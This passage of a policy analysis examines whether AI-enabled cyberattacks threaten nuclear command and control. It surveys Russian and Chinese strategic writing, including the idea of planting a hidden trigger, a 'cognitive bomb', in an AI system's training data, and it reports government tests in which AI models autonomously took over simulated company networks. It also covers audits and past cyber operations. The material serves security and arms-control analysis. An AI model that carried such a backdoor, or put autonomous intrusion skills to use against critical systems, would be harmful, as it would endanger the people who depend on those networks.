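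Karasev's most original idea is a category he calls "cognitive attack weapons", tools that influence how a human or artificial mind processes information. For example, an attacker could corrupt an AI system's training data to plant what he terms a "cognitive bomb", a hidden response triggered by a particular pattern in later data. The attacker could instead feed misleading data to an uncorrupted system once it is in use. Conventional cybersecurity may not help, because intact software can still reach the wrong conclusion.

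The concept is useful for analysing warning of a nuclear attack. A false radar track and a forged speech by a foreign president can both persuade a leader that an attack is coming, although different agencies would normally deal with them. But the definition is very broad, since newspaper editorials and honest diplomatic messages also influence how people process information. The defences also differ, because engineers can test an AI system, but not a president, against thousands of false inputs before relying on it.

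Karasev also worries that if a small country or even a private group can become a serious cyber power, nuclear stability may depend on people who have signed no arms control agreement. But he accepts that an attack with effects close to those of a weapon of mass destruction would need a specialist team, a lot of preparation and models of the target, which weakens his argument. A small group is more likely to cause trouble by carrying out a lesser attack during a crisis and making it look like a rival state's work.

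For the same reason, he objects to governments that publicly blame a state for a cyberattack without releasing evidence. He isn't a neutral observer, since Russia is often the state they blame, but a hasty accusation could make a nuclear crisis worse. He recommends that Washington and Moscow begin with joint guidelines for protecting NC3 and missile defences against third parties, which is a modest proposal compared with the threats he describes.

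### How much danger to nuclear deterrence?

Vassily Kashin, a specialist on China's military industry at the Russian Academy of Sciences, is among the most alarmed. In *Cyberweapons* (2019), he describes the essential control systems of governments and armed forces, including nuclear forces, as extremely vulnerable. He thinks that a successful first attack on them might cause panic, and that the victim might strike back, fearing it would soon be unable to.

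Kashin's main argument, however, is that the danger extends well beyond NC3. Navies are developing underwater drones that could hunt missile submarines, and Russia's Poseidon is meant to carry a nuclear weapon to an enemy coast. Kashin expects such autonomous systems to be easier to attack by cyber means than strategic communications, because there will be so many of them, and thinks they could be equally valuable targets. He also thinks that a state falling behind in the US-Chinese competition over cyber weapons might threaten nuclear escalation as its last means of deterrence, even if nobody had attacked a nuclear network.

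In 2019, Romashkina wrote that the influence of information technology on decisions to use nuclear weapons was the most serious threat in existence, "not in theory but in fact". *Information Technologies and International Security* (Romashkina, Markov and Stefanovich, 2023) still ranks the effect of false information on a launch decision as the most serious threat, but calls it unlikely. In her section of the book, Romashkina writes that states that fear hackers could disable their nuclear weapons might decide the weapons are less useful and reduce them, but she thinks they are more likely to build better-protected ones, which could start a new arms race.

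Dmitry Stefanovich, also at IMEMO, wrote the book's section on nuclear deterrence and is more specific about how an attacker might get in. He thinks malware from public networks could hardly reach launchers or warheads unless someone had broken the rules by connecting them to those networks. He considers infected storage devices and tampered components more realistic, and expects jamming to be a greater danger to submarines, aircraft and mobile launchers once they have left their bases. Old equipment may offer some of the best protection. He also thinks fear of cyberattack can be good for stability if it makes governments protect their networks better.

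Stefanovich accepts that a disarming cyberattack is possible in theory, but argues that keeping long-range missiles ready for rapid launch is still best for Russia and the United States because it guarantees retaliation. This is hard to reconcile with his warning that deliberately false data are the key threat to any automated retaliation, because false data are also most dangerous to human leaders when they have only minutes to check them.

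In a later article, *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, Stefanovich (2025) argues that new technologies are not inherently stabilising or destabilising, and that their effects depend on how states use them and how rivals react. He still considers strikes on NC3 the greatest threat where cyber and space security overlap.

These disagreements are hard to settle because none of the four can inspect the networks. Karasev says that secrecy prevents outsiders from judging how vulnerable the networks are overall, and that any assessment of new technology in NC3 is hypothetical. Kashin's confidence that these systems are extremely vulnerable therefore goes beyond the public evidence, as would equal confidence that they are safe.

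### China: paralysing the opponent's system

Chinese military writers think of a modern force as an "operation system", a network that connects sensors, command posts and weapons. According to Puranen and Kukkola, "informatised" warfare, which China's military currently prepares for, aims to make this system collapse without having to destroy the whole enemy force. An attacker would strike important points such as radars and command posts, and interrupt the flow of information by physical, electronic, cyber or psychological means. According to Kashin, a Chinese plan to combine cyberattacks, electronic warfare and strikes dates from the late 1990s. The Chinese approach closely resembles the Russian concept of disorganisation.

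Chinese authors expect AI to bring a much bigger change to warfare than most Russian authors do. They call the next stage "intelligentised" warfare. AI would analyse more battlefield data than any human staff could read and suggest plans to the commander, while autonomous weapons did more of the fighting. Success would depend on understanding the situation and acting faster than the opponent, and on confusing its leaders. In 2021, Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng expected AI to handle mainly routine tasks such as intelligence analysis until about 2030, and small autonomous swarms to be fighting by around 2050. They expected AI systems to command whole formations only in an undefined distant future. AI agents have improved so quickly since then that this timetable may already be too slow.

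Chinese strategists also use the term "information deterrence" for discouraging an opponent by showing that its networks could be paralysed. Gartzke and Lindsay's commitment problem applies here too, because proving that a particular way in exists helps the rival close it. An attacker could demonstrate skill without exposing its best methods by attacking a less important civilian network, but that wouldn't prove it could reach anything better protected. Romashkina hopes that agreements on cyber threats could lead to a policy of deterrence like the nuclear one, but such a policy would face the same difficulty.

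Chinese writing on AI pays little attention to nuclear deterrence. Puranen and Kukkola list strategic stability and deterrence as one of seven core assumptions in the Russian debate, but not among the six in the Chinese debate. Stefanovich also finds it hard to connect cyber threats with nuclear use in public Chinese documents, especially since China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Exceptions include Chinese statements that compare the consequences of cyberattacks with those of nuclear bombs. Chinese strategists may discuss the matter in secret or regard it as somebody else's subject, so the general silence doesn't show that they expect deterrence to survive AI.

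Pang Hongliang, of China's National Defence University, offers a reason to think escalation could stay under control. He expects autonomous weapons to make war less expensive and politically easier, so great powers will use force more often. But he thinks that if mainly robotic forces fight at sea or in deserts, far from large populations, few people will die and governments will find it easier to limit the war.

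Pang may be right that leaders feel less pressure to avenge a sunken drone than a sunken ship and its crew. But his argument fits badly with the rest of Chinese doctrine. Attacks on an operation system target radars and command posts, and attacks on the opponent's thinking mainly target its top leaders. A government that tolerated losing many drones might still panic if its warning radars failed. China would also have reason to fear the same approach from the United States, since Arceneaux finds that China delegates launch authority late in a crisis.

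### What Russian forces actually use

Russia's command systems are much less orderly than its theories of command suggest. For two decades, the Ministry of Defence has tried to build one automated system connecting sensors, commanders and weapons. It wrote detailed standards and adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, but CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds no complete version of the automated system in use at the tactical level. An earlier tactical system, reportedly used in exercises in 2016, had unreliable data links and poor resistance to electronic warfare.

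Russian soldiers in Ukraine instead navigated with AlpineQuest, a mapping app for hikers, and used Discord, a chat service for gamers, to coordinate attacks. In early 2025, a tampered version of AlpineQuest was secretly sending out users' locations and files. Russia banned Discord in 2024, but many units kept using it by disguising their internet connections.

Military and volunteer engineers then developed replacements. The most successful, Glaz/Groza, turns drone footage into coordinates and firing instructions for artillery, and has cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to a few minutes. A Russian colonel told an interviewer that drones now carry out up to 80 percent of all fire missions, which helps explain why the military has put more effort into tools like this than into the grand design.

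In Russian plans for command, AI supports human commanders, who keep the authority to decide. Russian specialists rate their image and sound recognition as close to ready or already usable in combat, but consider their text analysis experimental. Russia is therefore further along with AI that finds targets than with AI that could help commanders plan, since they spend more than half of their planning time on documents.

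The improvised tools complicate the theory of disorganisation, because a planner who models the enemy's command as a fixed system may not expect soldiers who lose one program to switch to another. But Russian engineers took months or longer to develop replacements, and a nuclear command network under attack might have less than half an hour to adapt.

Russian practice also conflicts with Russian scholars' security advice. Stefanovich recommends using only domestic equipment and software that are as incompatible as possible with international standards. But CSIS reports that Russian developers adapt American, Chinese and European AI models for military work. Such models could contain the kind of hidden response that Karasev fears. Nothing in the CSIS study suggests that Russia uses them in its nuclear forces, though the temptation to borrow good software presumably extends beyond tactical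 systems.

### Does the wider definition help?

Under the 1990 definition, an intrusion into a missile-warning satellite clearly threatens strategic stability, because it could give one side a reason to strike first. An attack on a power grid or a propaganda campaign before an election matters only if it creates a similar incentive. Under the 2016 approach, all three could count as threats to strategic stability.

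The older definition focuses on preventing a first strike. Stefanovich gives the best reason for looking beyond it, which is that states can avoid a first strike and still fight below that level. New technology offers more and more options for such fighting, and conventional weapons can increasingly do jobs that once required nuclear ones. If a nuclear war is most likely to grow out of a conflict of this kind, a policy that considers only nuclear arsenals will address the danger too late. Russia has therefore sought arms control that covers nuclear and conventional strategic weapons, both offensive and defensive. In 2021, its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, also wanted to include cybersecurity and outer space in a new "security equation" with the United States.

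In his foreword to the book by Romashkina and colleagues, the Russian arms control scholar Alexei Arbatov writes that Russia, China and their partners see the main danger in foreign influence on public opinion, which could encourage opposition movements and "colour revolutions". The United States and its allies emphasise freedom of information and want narrower rules on military and political uses of information technology. A definition that includes every kind of information weapon would therefore bring a dispute about censorship into negotiations about nuclear war.

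The wider term is also easy for either side to interpret in its own favour. Romashkina's list of disturbances names US missile defence and the US Space Force but no Russian weapon, and Stefanovich judges that Russia's hypersonic missiles have so far been mostly stabilising. American officials could no doubt write a list that favours their own side just as much. Until the two sides agree on how to measure stability, calling something "destabilising" may mean little more than that it belongs to the other side.

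The wider definition points to a real risk, but the older one already covers the most serious part of that risk, interference with NC3. An intruder who can blind a warning system or delay an order changes the incentives for a first strike, just as an accurate missile does. The 1990 list of remedies, however, is out of date because it dealt with warheads and launchers but not networks. Governments could extend the list to networks without changing the definition, which would respect Romashkina's wish to preserve the essence of the Cold War idea.

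Romashkina proposes limits on offensive cyber capabilities, a ban on attacks against certain targets, mainly military ones, and a convention against harmful uses of information technology in the nuclear sphere. She also wants the United States, Russia and China to agree on how a state would probably respond if it detected an attack on its strategic forces. Arbatov thinks specific agreements between states are hardly realistic in the foreseeable future. In 2021 all 193 UN members approved a report on responsible behaviour, but its provisions are voluntary, and he considers them very far from what states do in secret. He favours continued talks, but insists that abandoning traditional nuclear arms control would make progress on information weapons impossible.

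Stefanovich suggests a smaller step, in which the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty could declare that they understand the consequences of interfering with NC3 and want to avoid actions that look like interference. They could also explain the purpose of any weapon that another of the five finds threatening. Neither measure requires a common definition of strategic stability, although he doubts that the political will exists. Such a promise would also be hard to enforce, because a government that found an intruder in its NC3 would still face Acton's problem of telling espionage from attack.

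## Can AI systems break into nuclear control networks?

All four positions depend partly on how easily an attacker using AI could get into NC3. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect defenders to find most intruders in time, Pimpale's scheme needs only a short interruption, and Acton worries about intrusions that do no damage but frighten the people who discover them. Nobody has published a test of AI against a real nuclear network. The nearest public evidence comes from simulated company networks, where results have changed a great deal in 2026.

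### Tests on simulated networks

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results for two OpenAI models on its hardest test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test, Zero Energy, as the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, Zero Energy contains no deliberate weakness. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's reviewers saw no complete route to the target.

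AISI told the models to take administrator control of the company's research systems but gave them no passwords or plan. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every time.

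GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the test and expected no model released in 2026 to pass it. The price matters for the shortage of experts that Sulmeyer describes, because $168 would buy perhaps an hour or two of a human specialist's time.

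Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. A setup error let the models reach internal servers from the start, so they effectively began inside the network, though still without passwords. OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were off. Automated protection software ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections, which didn't work well in the simulation, and the software had no updates from September or later. The network was small and had no real users.

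Other conditions made the task harder, such as the models' lack of internet access. AISI treats the results as a minimum because it thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could have improved them.

Twelve successes in 12 runs also don't prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate were 78 percent, it would have about a one in 20 chance of a perfect score. That rate would be enough for most criminals, but not for a nuclear attacker who needs to fail only about once in 500 attempts on each channel. To show that GPT-6.2 Astra was that reliable, AISI would need about 1,500 runs without a failure. At $168 each, they would cost about $250,000, which is little for a state. AI could therefore make it cheap to rehearse an attack on a copy of a rival's network, but how useful the rehearsals were would depend on how accurate the copy was.

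### How fast the results have changed

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results on AISI's easier test, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say how it would do against a well-defended one.

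Mythos did not finish a second test, Cooling Tower, which simulates a network with industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result said little about its skill with the industrial part. A newer version of Mythos completed both tests the following month, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Test network | Model | Reported | Runs that reached the goal |
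|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (weakly defended, industrial) | Newer Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened, no security team) | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

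AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. The tasks are now becoming too easy to measure further progress. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them. None of the tasks requires a model to stay hidden in a network for months, which someone attacking NC3 would probably have to do.

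In a different set of tests, the security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra problems involving real software and hardware, at four levels of difficulty. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy problems, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite" (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Astra had a perfect score on AISI's hardest network, but it failed on most of Irregular's hard problems. For a target as unusual as NC3, Irregular's results may be a better guide than AISI's.

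OpenAI rates both Astra models at "Critical", the top cyber level in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy looks much like the second. The first is closer to what an attack on NC3 would require, but a model that can break into many critical systems may still be unable to break into the best-protected ones.

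These abilities will soon spread beyond a few American companies. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because AISI finds that downloadable models trail the leading ones by four to six months, down from its 2025 estimate of six to 10 months. Anyone who downloads such a model can also try to remove its safeguards. Nuclear states without a leading AI company will therefore have access to capable tools. So will third parties like those in Acton's scenario, who break in during a crisis and leave the victim to blame its rival.

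### How NC3 differs from a company network

AISI's models started on a machine already connected to their target. A real attacker has to gain that access first, which is probably the hardest part of attacking NC3, because much of it has no connection to public networks (a separation known as an air gap).

An air gap is a particular problem for AI. AISI observed the Astra models forming hypotheses, testing them on the network and building tools as they went. In the median run, GPT-6.2 Astra processed 73 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Models this large run in data centres, and an air gap prevents such a long exchange between the data centre and the target. The attacker would have to send in a finished program, or smuggle in enough hardware to run a smaller model. AI could help to write the program, but a finished program can't adapt to surprises the way the Astra models did.

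NC3 is never completely isolated, though. It has to take in radio signals and sensor data. Hays points out that the military satellites that would carry nuclear orders are used mostly for conventional traffic. Equipment also needs spare parts and software updates, and Stefanovich considers infected storage devices and tampered components the most realistic ways in.

Stanislav Abaimov and Paul Ingram made a similar argument about Britain's Trident missile submarines in *Hacking UK Trident* (2017), a study for the British American Security Information Council, a think tank. A submarine on patrol has no internet connection, which had reassured British officials, but they argued that an attacker could plant malicious software earlier, while contractors were building or refitting the submarine or updating its systems. Abaimov and Ingram had no evidence that this had happened. If they are right,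 a submarine's security on patrol depends on how secure its shipyards and suppliers are, and their networks look much more like the ones in AISI's tests.

Old and unusual equipment also gives some protection. Hays writes that analogue systems are less exposed to some modern forms of cyberattack, and an AI model's training data presumably includes few manuals for them. The Cooling Tower result is a mild warning against relying on this, since a model got through a network with specialised equipment only a month after an earlier version had failed. That equipment was industrial, however, and industrial equipment has public manuals and many civilian users.

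Secrecy may protect NC3 less than people expect once an intruder is inside. The Astra models found their way around Zero Energy without a map. But exploring a network leaves traces, and nobody was looking for them during these runs. Haigh says such attacks would be detectable, which helps only if defenders react in time. Even in the fastest run, defenders would have had more than five hours to do so.

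A missile's flight is far shorter than those five hours, so an attacker would have to break in beforehand and wait, which carries the risk of discovery that Winter-Levy stresses.

Some steps in NC3 also require people to do something physical. Two authorised operators have to confirm and carry out a launch order, and no one knows enough to arm a weapon alone. These rules make it very hard for a hacker to launch a missile, because a hacker with an administrator's password would still need both operators to turn their keys. But the rules do little to stop a hacker from blocking the order before it reaches the operators.

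### What auditors have found

The most relevant official findings are not public. In June 2025, the US Department of Defense's inspector general finished the *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), which examined whether the department could do so after a nuclear attack. Its public page says only that the report contains classified information and that no redacted version is available. In January 2026, the same office announced an *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026) to assess what the department has done about cyber risks in "high-risk" NC3 systems, but the announcement contains no findings.

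The published audits deal mainly with neighbouring systems. One, the inspector general's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (2026), covered installations that the department counts as critical infrastructure. MeriTalk reports that the Air Force had made progress, but that staff shortages and poor communication had left some high-risk flaws unresolved. The auditors were following up flaws that the department's own assessments had already identified, so the Air Force needed more people to fix them rather than better detection tools.

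The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the US warhead stockpile, had more basic problems. In 2022 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency had fully adopted only four of six basic cybersecurity practices in its ordinary computer systems. It also had no strategy for managing cyber risks to the technology in the weapons themselves (FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*). The agency agreed with all nine GAO recommendations but had not fully carried out any by May 2023, according to a GAO follow-up.

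Goldstein and Salib argue that warheads are safe from hackers because they are simple and not networked. The GAO's findings weaken this argument a little. The National Nuclear Security Administration and its contractors are putting more digital systems into weapons and into the machines that make them, and the agency was still listing the systems that might be vulnerable (HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*). A component that had been tampered with could in principle disable a weapon without anyone gaining access to a command link. The GAO did not report that this had happened.

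The public audits of NC3 itself are older and mostly about management. The Air Force owns about 70 percent of the department's NC3 systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The GAO found that the service had focused its oversight on keeping current systems running and lacked the resources to deal with their long-term needs (Defense Daily's *Air Force's Nuclear Command, Control and Communications Face Challenges, GAO Says*). In *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2018), the GAO credited the department with progress on the recommendations of a 2015 review of NC3. These findings suggest an organisation that was slow to plan, but they don't show whether an intruder could get in.

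The Pentagon's ability to test its own defences is also in doubt. Its independent test office carried out more than 50 cyber assessments for its fiscal 2018 report and found a gap between the Pentagon's red teams, the staff who play the attacker, and advanced real attackers (ExecutiveGov). If the red teams are weaker than real attackers, a system that withstands them may still be vulnerable. The office has since shrunk, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites a GAO finding that it removed 90 of the 173 weapons programmes on its May 2025 oversight list. Some of the 90 had ended or merged with others, and it isn't clear how many had anything to do with NC3. The Pentagon could use an AI system that costs $168 a run to make up for some of the lost expertise.

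Years before these AI results, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, wanted Washington to talk to Russia and China about "uncertainty in the cyber foundations" of nuclear command and attack warning (Air & Space Forces Magazine). The audits are much stronger evidence of this uncertainty than of any particular estimate of how weak NC3 is.

### Replacing old equipment with new

The United States is replacing much of its NC3 with digital equipment. Hays lists a new generation of strategic communications satellites, due by the 2030s, a new ground system for the missile-warning satellites, and a successor to the E-4B command aircraft. The biggest project is Sentinel, the missile that will replace the Minuteman III. It requires the Air Force to replace more than 600 facilities in five states, including silos and command centres, at a cost of at least $141 billion.

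Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026) summarises the GAO's concerns about Sentinel, whose first flight has slipped by about four years to March 2028. Sentinel depends heavily on software, but the Air Force and its main contractor, Northrop Grumman, have not settled the software's design or delivery schedule. Minuteman III may have to stay in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, and the Air Force has no comprehensive plan for managing the risks of the changeover.

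Old and new equipment will therefore have to work side by side for a long time. Hays is especially worried about the points where they connect, which he considers more susceptible to malicious software and false signals. Connecting an old radio to a digital network, for example, may expose it to hackers for the first time.

New systems are also easier to protect in some ways. Engineers can build in modern encryption, watch a digital network for intruders and repair its software, none of which is easy with equipment from the 1970s. The delay to Sentinel's software may even help, because designers can still use AI to look for flaws before the Air Force installs it. But that takes time, and the managers of a programme already four years late may be reluctant to delay it further.

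Modernisation also makes it harder for the United States to decide which systems to trust. Hays says the main missile-warning and strategic communications satellites have gone through nuclear certification, a formal process meant to ensure that a system does exactly what its designers intended, even under attack. The military is now launching large numbers of cheaper satellites, whose data may feed into NC3 without this certification, faster than officials can work out the rules. Hays asks how much weight staff should give to this data. An attacker trying to confuse a missile warning might find these satellites an easier target than the certified ones. Such an attack would target trust in the data, which is Schneider's main worry.

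### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders have the same AI models as attackers, and they are better placed to use them because they have the designs and source code and can test the real equipment. A network's owner can inspect it cheaply by running GPT-6.2 Astra against it, as an attacker would. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that the Pentagon is already bringing AI into NC3 cybersecurity, and Hays describes work by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on software agents that defend important networks by themselves. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how a government cyber centre has been trying out leading models for defence across the public sector.

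Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone repairs it. AISI notes that defenders using recent models have reported significant advances in finding flaws, but the Air Force audit shows that known flaws can go unrepaired for lack of staff. If AI finds flaws faster than engineers can repair them, the backlog will grow.

A hypothetical example shows how much the backlog matters. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, the defender's AI finds 90 of them, and an attacker's AI has a one in five chance of finding any given flaw. If engineers repair all 90, the attacker can expect to find two of the remaining 10. If they repair only 10, 90 flaws remain and the attacker can expect to find 18, even though the defender's AI is equally good in both cases. In practice, both sides may use similar models and find the same flaws. Prompt repair would then be even more useful, because it would fix the flaws that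 the attacker was about to discover.

A military commander can order engineers to repair a flaw in NC3, but the repair may still be slow. The NCSC now tells organisations to repair flaws in exposed systems within hours, a standard that a nuclear command system probably could not meet. Certified equipment presumably needs checking again after a change, and a hasty repair could break a link or cause a false alarm. Submarines may have to wait for repairs until they return to port. In the contest of relative speed that Winter-Levy describes, repair is therefore likely to be the defender's slowest step, and better AI will speed it up only if it can also test the repairs well enough to satisfy the people who certify them.

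### Supporting systems, NC3 and silence

People who say that AI could "hack nuclear command and control" may mean any of three things, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

They may mean that AI could break into a connected system that NC3 relies on, such as a contractor's office network or the power supply at a base. The evidence supports this claim well. Haigh thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks without human help. But he warns that AISI's test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The Air Force audit suggests some military sites have known flaws too. Such an intrusion wouldn't stop a launch order by itself, but it could cause the misunderstandings that Acton describes.

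They may instead mean that AI could get into NC3 itself. This is plausible, and Winter-Levy accepts that NC3 almost certainly contains exploitable flaws. But no public test has combined an air gap, unfamiliar equipment and an alert security team. AISI's next version of Zero Energy should provide slightly better evidence, since it will have stronger isolation and will start some models outside the network. A government could provide much better evidence by letting a leading model attack a faithful copy of part of its NC3 while the usual operators were on duty. The inspector general's audit could also show whether the Pentagon is leaving known flaws in NC3 unrepaired, as the Air Force did at its bases.

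No public evidence supports the most serious claim, that AI could disable NC3 when a government wants to retaliate. An attacker who can break into one network can't necessarily stay hidden long enough to prepare and then disable many channels together at a chosen time. To test the claim, a government would have to measure whether valid orders still reached the crews during an attack, as well as whether the attacker got in. The United States already counts successful connections in exercises such as Giant Ball. It could run a similar exercise on a replica, with an AI red team attacking several channels at once, to see whether channels that are supposed to be independent fail together.

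A government would almost certainly classify the results of such an exercise. Outsiders, including a rival's intelligence service, might see only indirect signs, such as an urgent budget request or the sudden replacement of a radio system. The rival would then have to guess whether the repairs had worked.

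## Has disrupting control systems worked in real conflicts?

AI's success at breaking into test networks matters for nuclear strategy only if a government planning a war can rely on the resulting disruption to begin on time and last long enough. No publicly known wartime operation has disrupted a nuclear state's NC3, so the evidence comes from cases involving satellite modems, air defences, power supplies and missile tests, and from a 2010 accident inside the US nuclear force.

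### The Viasat attack

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to KA-SAT, a communications satellite belonging to the US company Viasat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) attributes the attack to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attackers got into the ground network that manages the service and sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. The satellite kept working, but most of the active modems in Ukraine went offline, as did many more across Europe. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* adds that 5,800 wind turbines malfunctioned. The GRU presumably did not need this for its invasion. Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours,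 but many modems needed a reset or a replacement, and the company had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones by the end of March.

It is much less clear how much losing Viasat hurt Ukraine's army. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first spoke of a "really huge loss in communications", then said that Viasat had only been a backup and that the army's main landlines had stayed up (Bateman, 2022, *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*). Commanders who defended Kyiv described losing contact with front-line soldiers, but they blamed jamming. Bateman thinks it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the loss of Viasat made the jamming worse.

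The outage lasted far longer than a nuclear attacker would need, but the attack took effect slowly. Viasat detected the first malicious traffic at 03:02 UTC, and the largest wave of modems went offline between about 04:15 and 05:00, when engineers had been fighting the attack for over an hour. Such a delay hardly matters in a land invasion, but a nuclear state that noticed an attack on its command links an hour before the missiles arrived could put its forces on alert or send its mobile launchers out of their bases.

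### Cyberattacks in the wider Ukraine war

Kostyuk and Zhukov's *Invisible Digital Front* (2017), the most systematic study of whether cyberattacks affect fighting, covers an earlier phase of the war. It compared 1,841 cyberattacks with 26,289 physical operations by government and pro-Russian rebel forces in eastern Ukraine, mostly between 2014 and 2016. Violence by one side should have fallen shortly after a burst of cyberattacks by the other if the attacks worked as coercion, or risen if they provoked the victim. Kostyuk and Zhukov found little or no effect in either direction, and data from Syria's civil war gave a similar result. Hackers on both sides had trouble even responding to battlefield events.

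Most of the attacks in the study were minor, such as flooding a website with traffic. The result is good evidence that a large volume of low-level hacking doesn't change how armies fight, but weak evidence about what one carefully prepared attack on a vital link could do. Kostyuk and Zhukov suggest that the disconnect between hacking and fighting may be temporary. They compare cyber operations to air power in the First World War, when armies used aircraft for reconnaissance but had not yet learned to use them to shape battles.

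Russia tried much harder in 2022. According to Microsoft figures that Bateman cites, destructive cyberattacks hit 22 Ukrainian organisations in the first week of the invasion. The average fell to about three a week over the next five weeks, and to one a week by mid-April. In March, an attack on Ukrtelecom, Ukraine's largest landline provider, led to an 85 percent loss of connectivity, but the company had largely restored service by the next day. In April, defenders stopped an attack meant to cut power to at least 1.5 million people.

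The steep decline is a problem for a state planning a long war, but less so for one planning a nuclear first strike, which would need only the opening burst. Microsoft found, though, that even the opening burst had limited operational impact on the victims. Bateman knows of no confirmed case in which Russian hackers directly disrupted Ukrainian military equipment in the field. He notes that much of this equipment dated from the Soviet era and presumably had little or no network connection, which gives some support to the idea that old hardware protects NC3.

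Some Western officials think outsiders underestimate Russia's cyber operations. In April 2022, David Cattler and Daniel Black, two NATO intelligence officials, called them Russia's biggest military success of the war. But Russia had just failed to take Kyiv and had few other successes at the time.

### Iran's air defences, June 2025

*Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) includes early-warning radars among the targets that hackers could disrupt to let an army approach unseen. The United States says it did something similar in June 2025, when its bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan in Operation Midnight Hammer. *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026), an article in The Record, cites several officials who said a cyberattack had helped prevent Iran from firing surface-to-air missiles at the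 aircraft.

The attackers targeted what the officials called an "aim point", a device such as a router or server, on a separate military system connected to the fortified sites, rather than breaking into the sites themselves. None of the officials would identify the device, and nobody has said how long the disruption lasted or how Iran recovered. The disruption may not have needed to last long, because the aircraft hit all three sites in less than half an hour.

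General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has publicly confirmed that US Cyber Command supported the raid. The more specific claims come from anonymous officials, and the experts who explained the command's possible role to DefenseScoop (2025) were speaking hypothetically.

Other causes could explain why Iran didn't fire. Israel had been bombing Iranian air defences for more than a week, and the B-2 bombers are hard to see on radar. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among 'First Movers' in Strikes Against Iran* reports that the US Space Force's electromagnetic warfare units, which operate jammers, also protected the bombers. The cyberattack may have made the raid safer, but nobody outside the government can tell how the bombers would have fared without it.

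### Caracas, January 2026

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. President Trump said a "certain expertise" had turned off the city's lights, and officials told The Record that cyber operations had cut the power and disrupted air defence radar and handheld radios.

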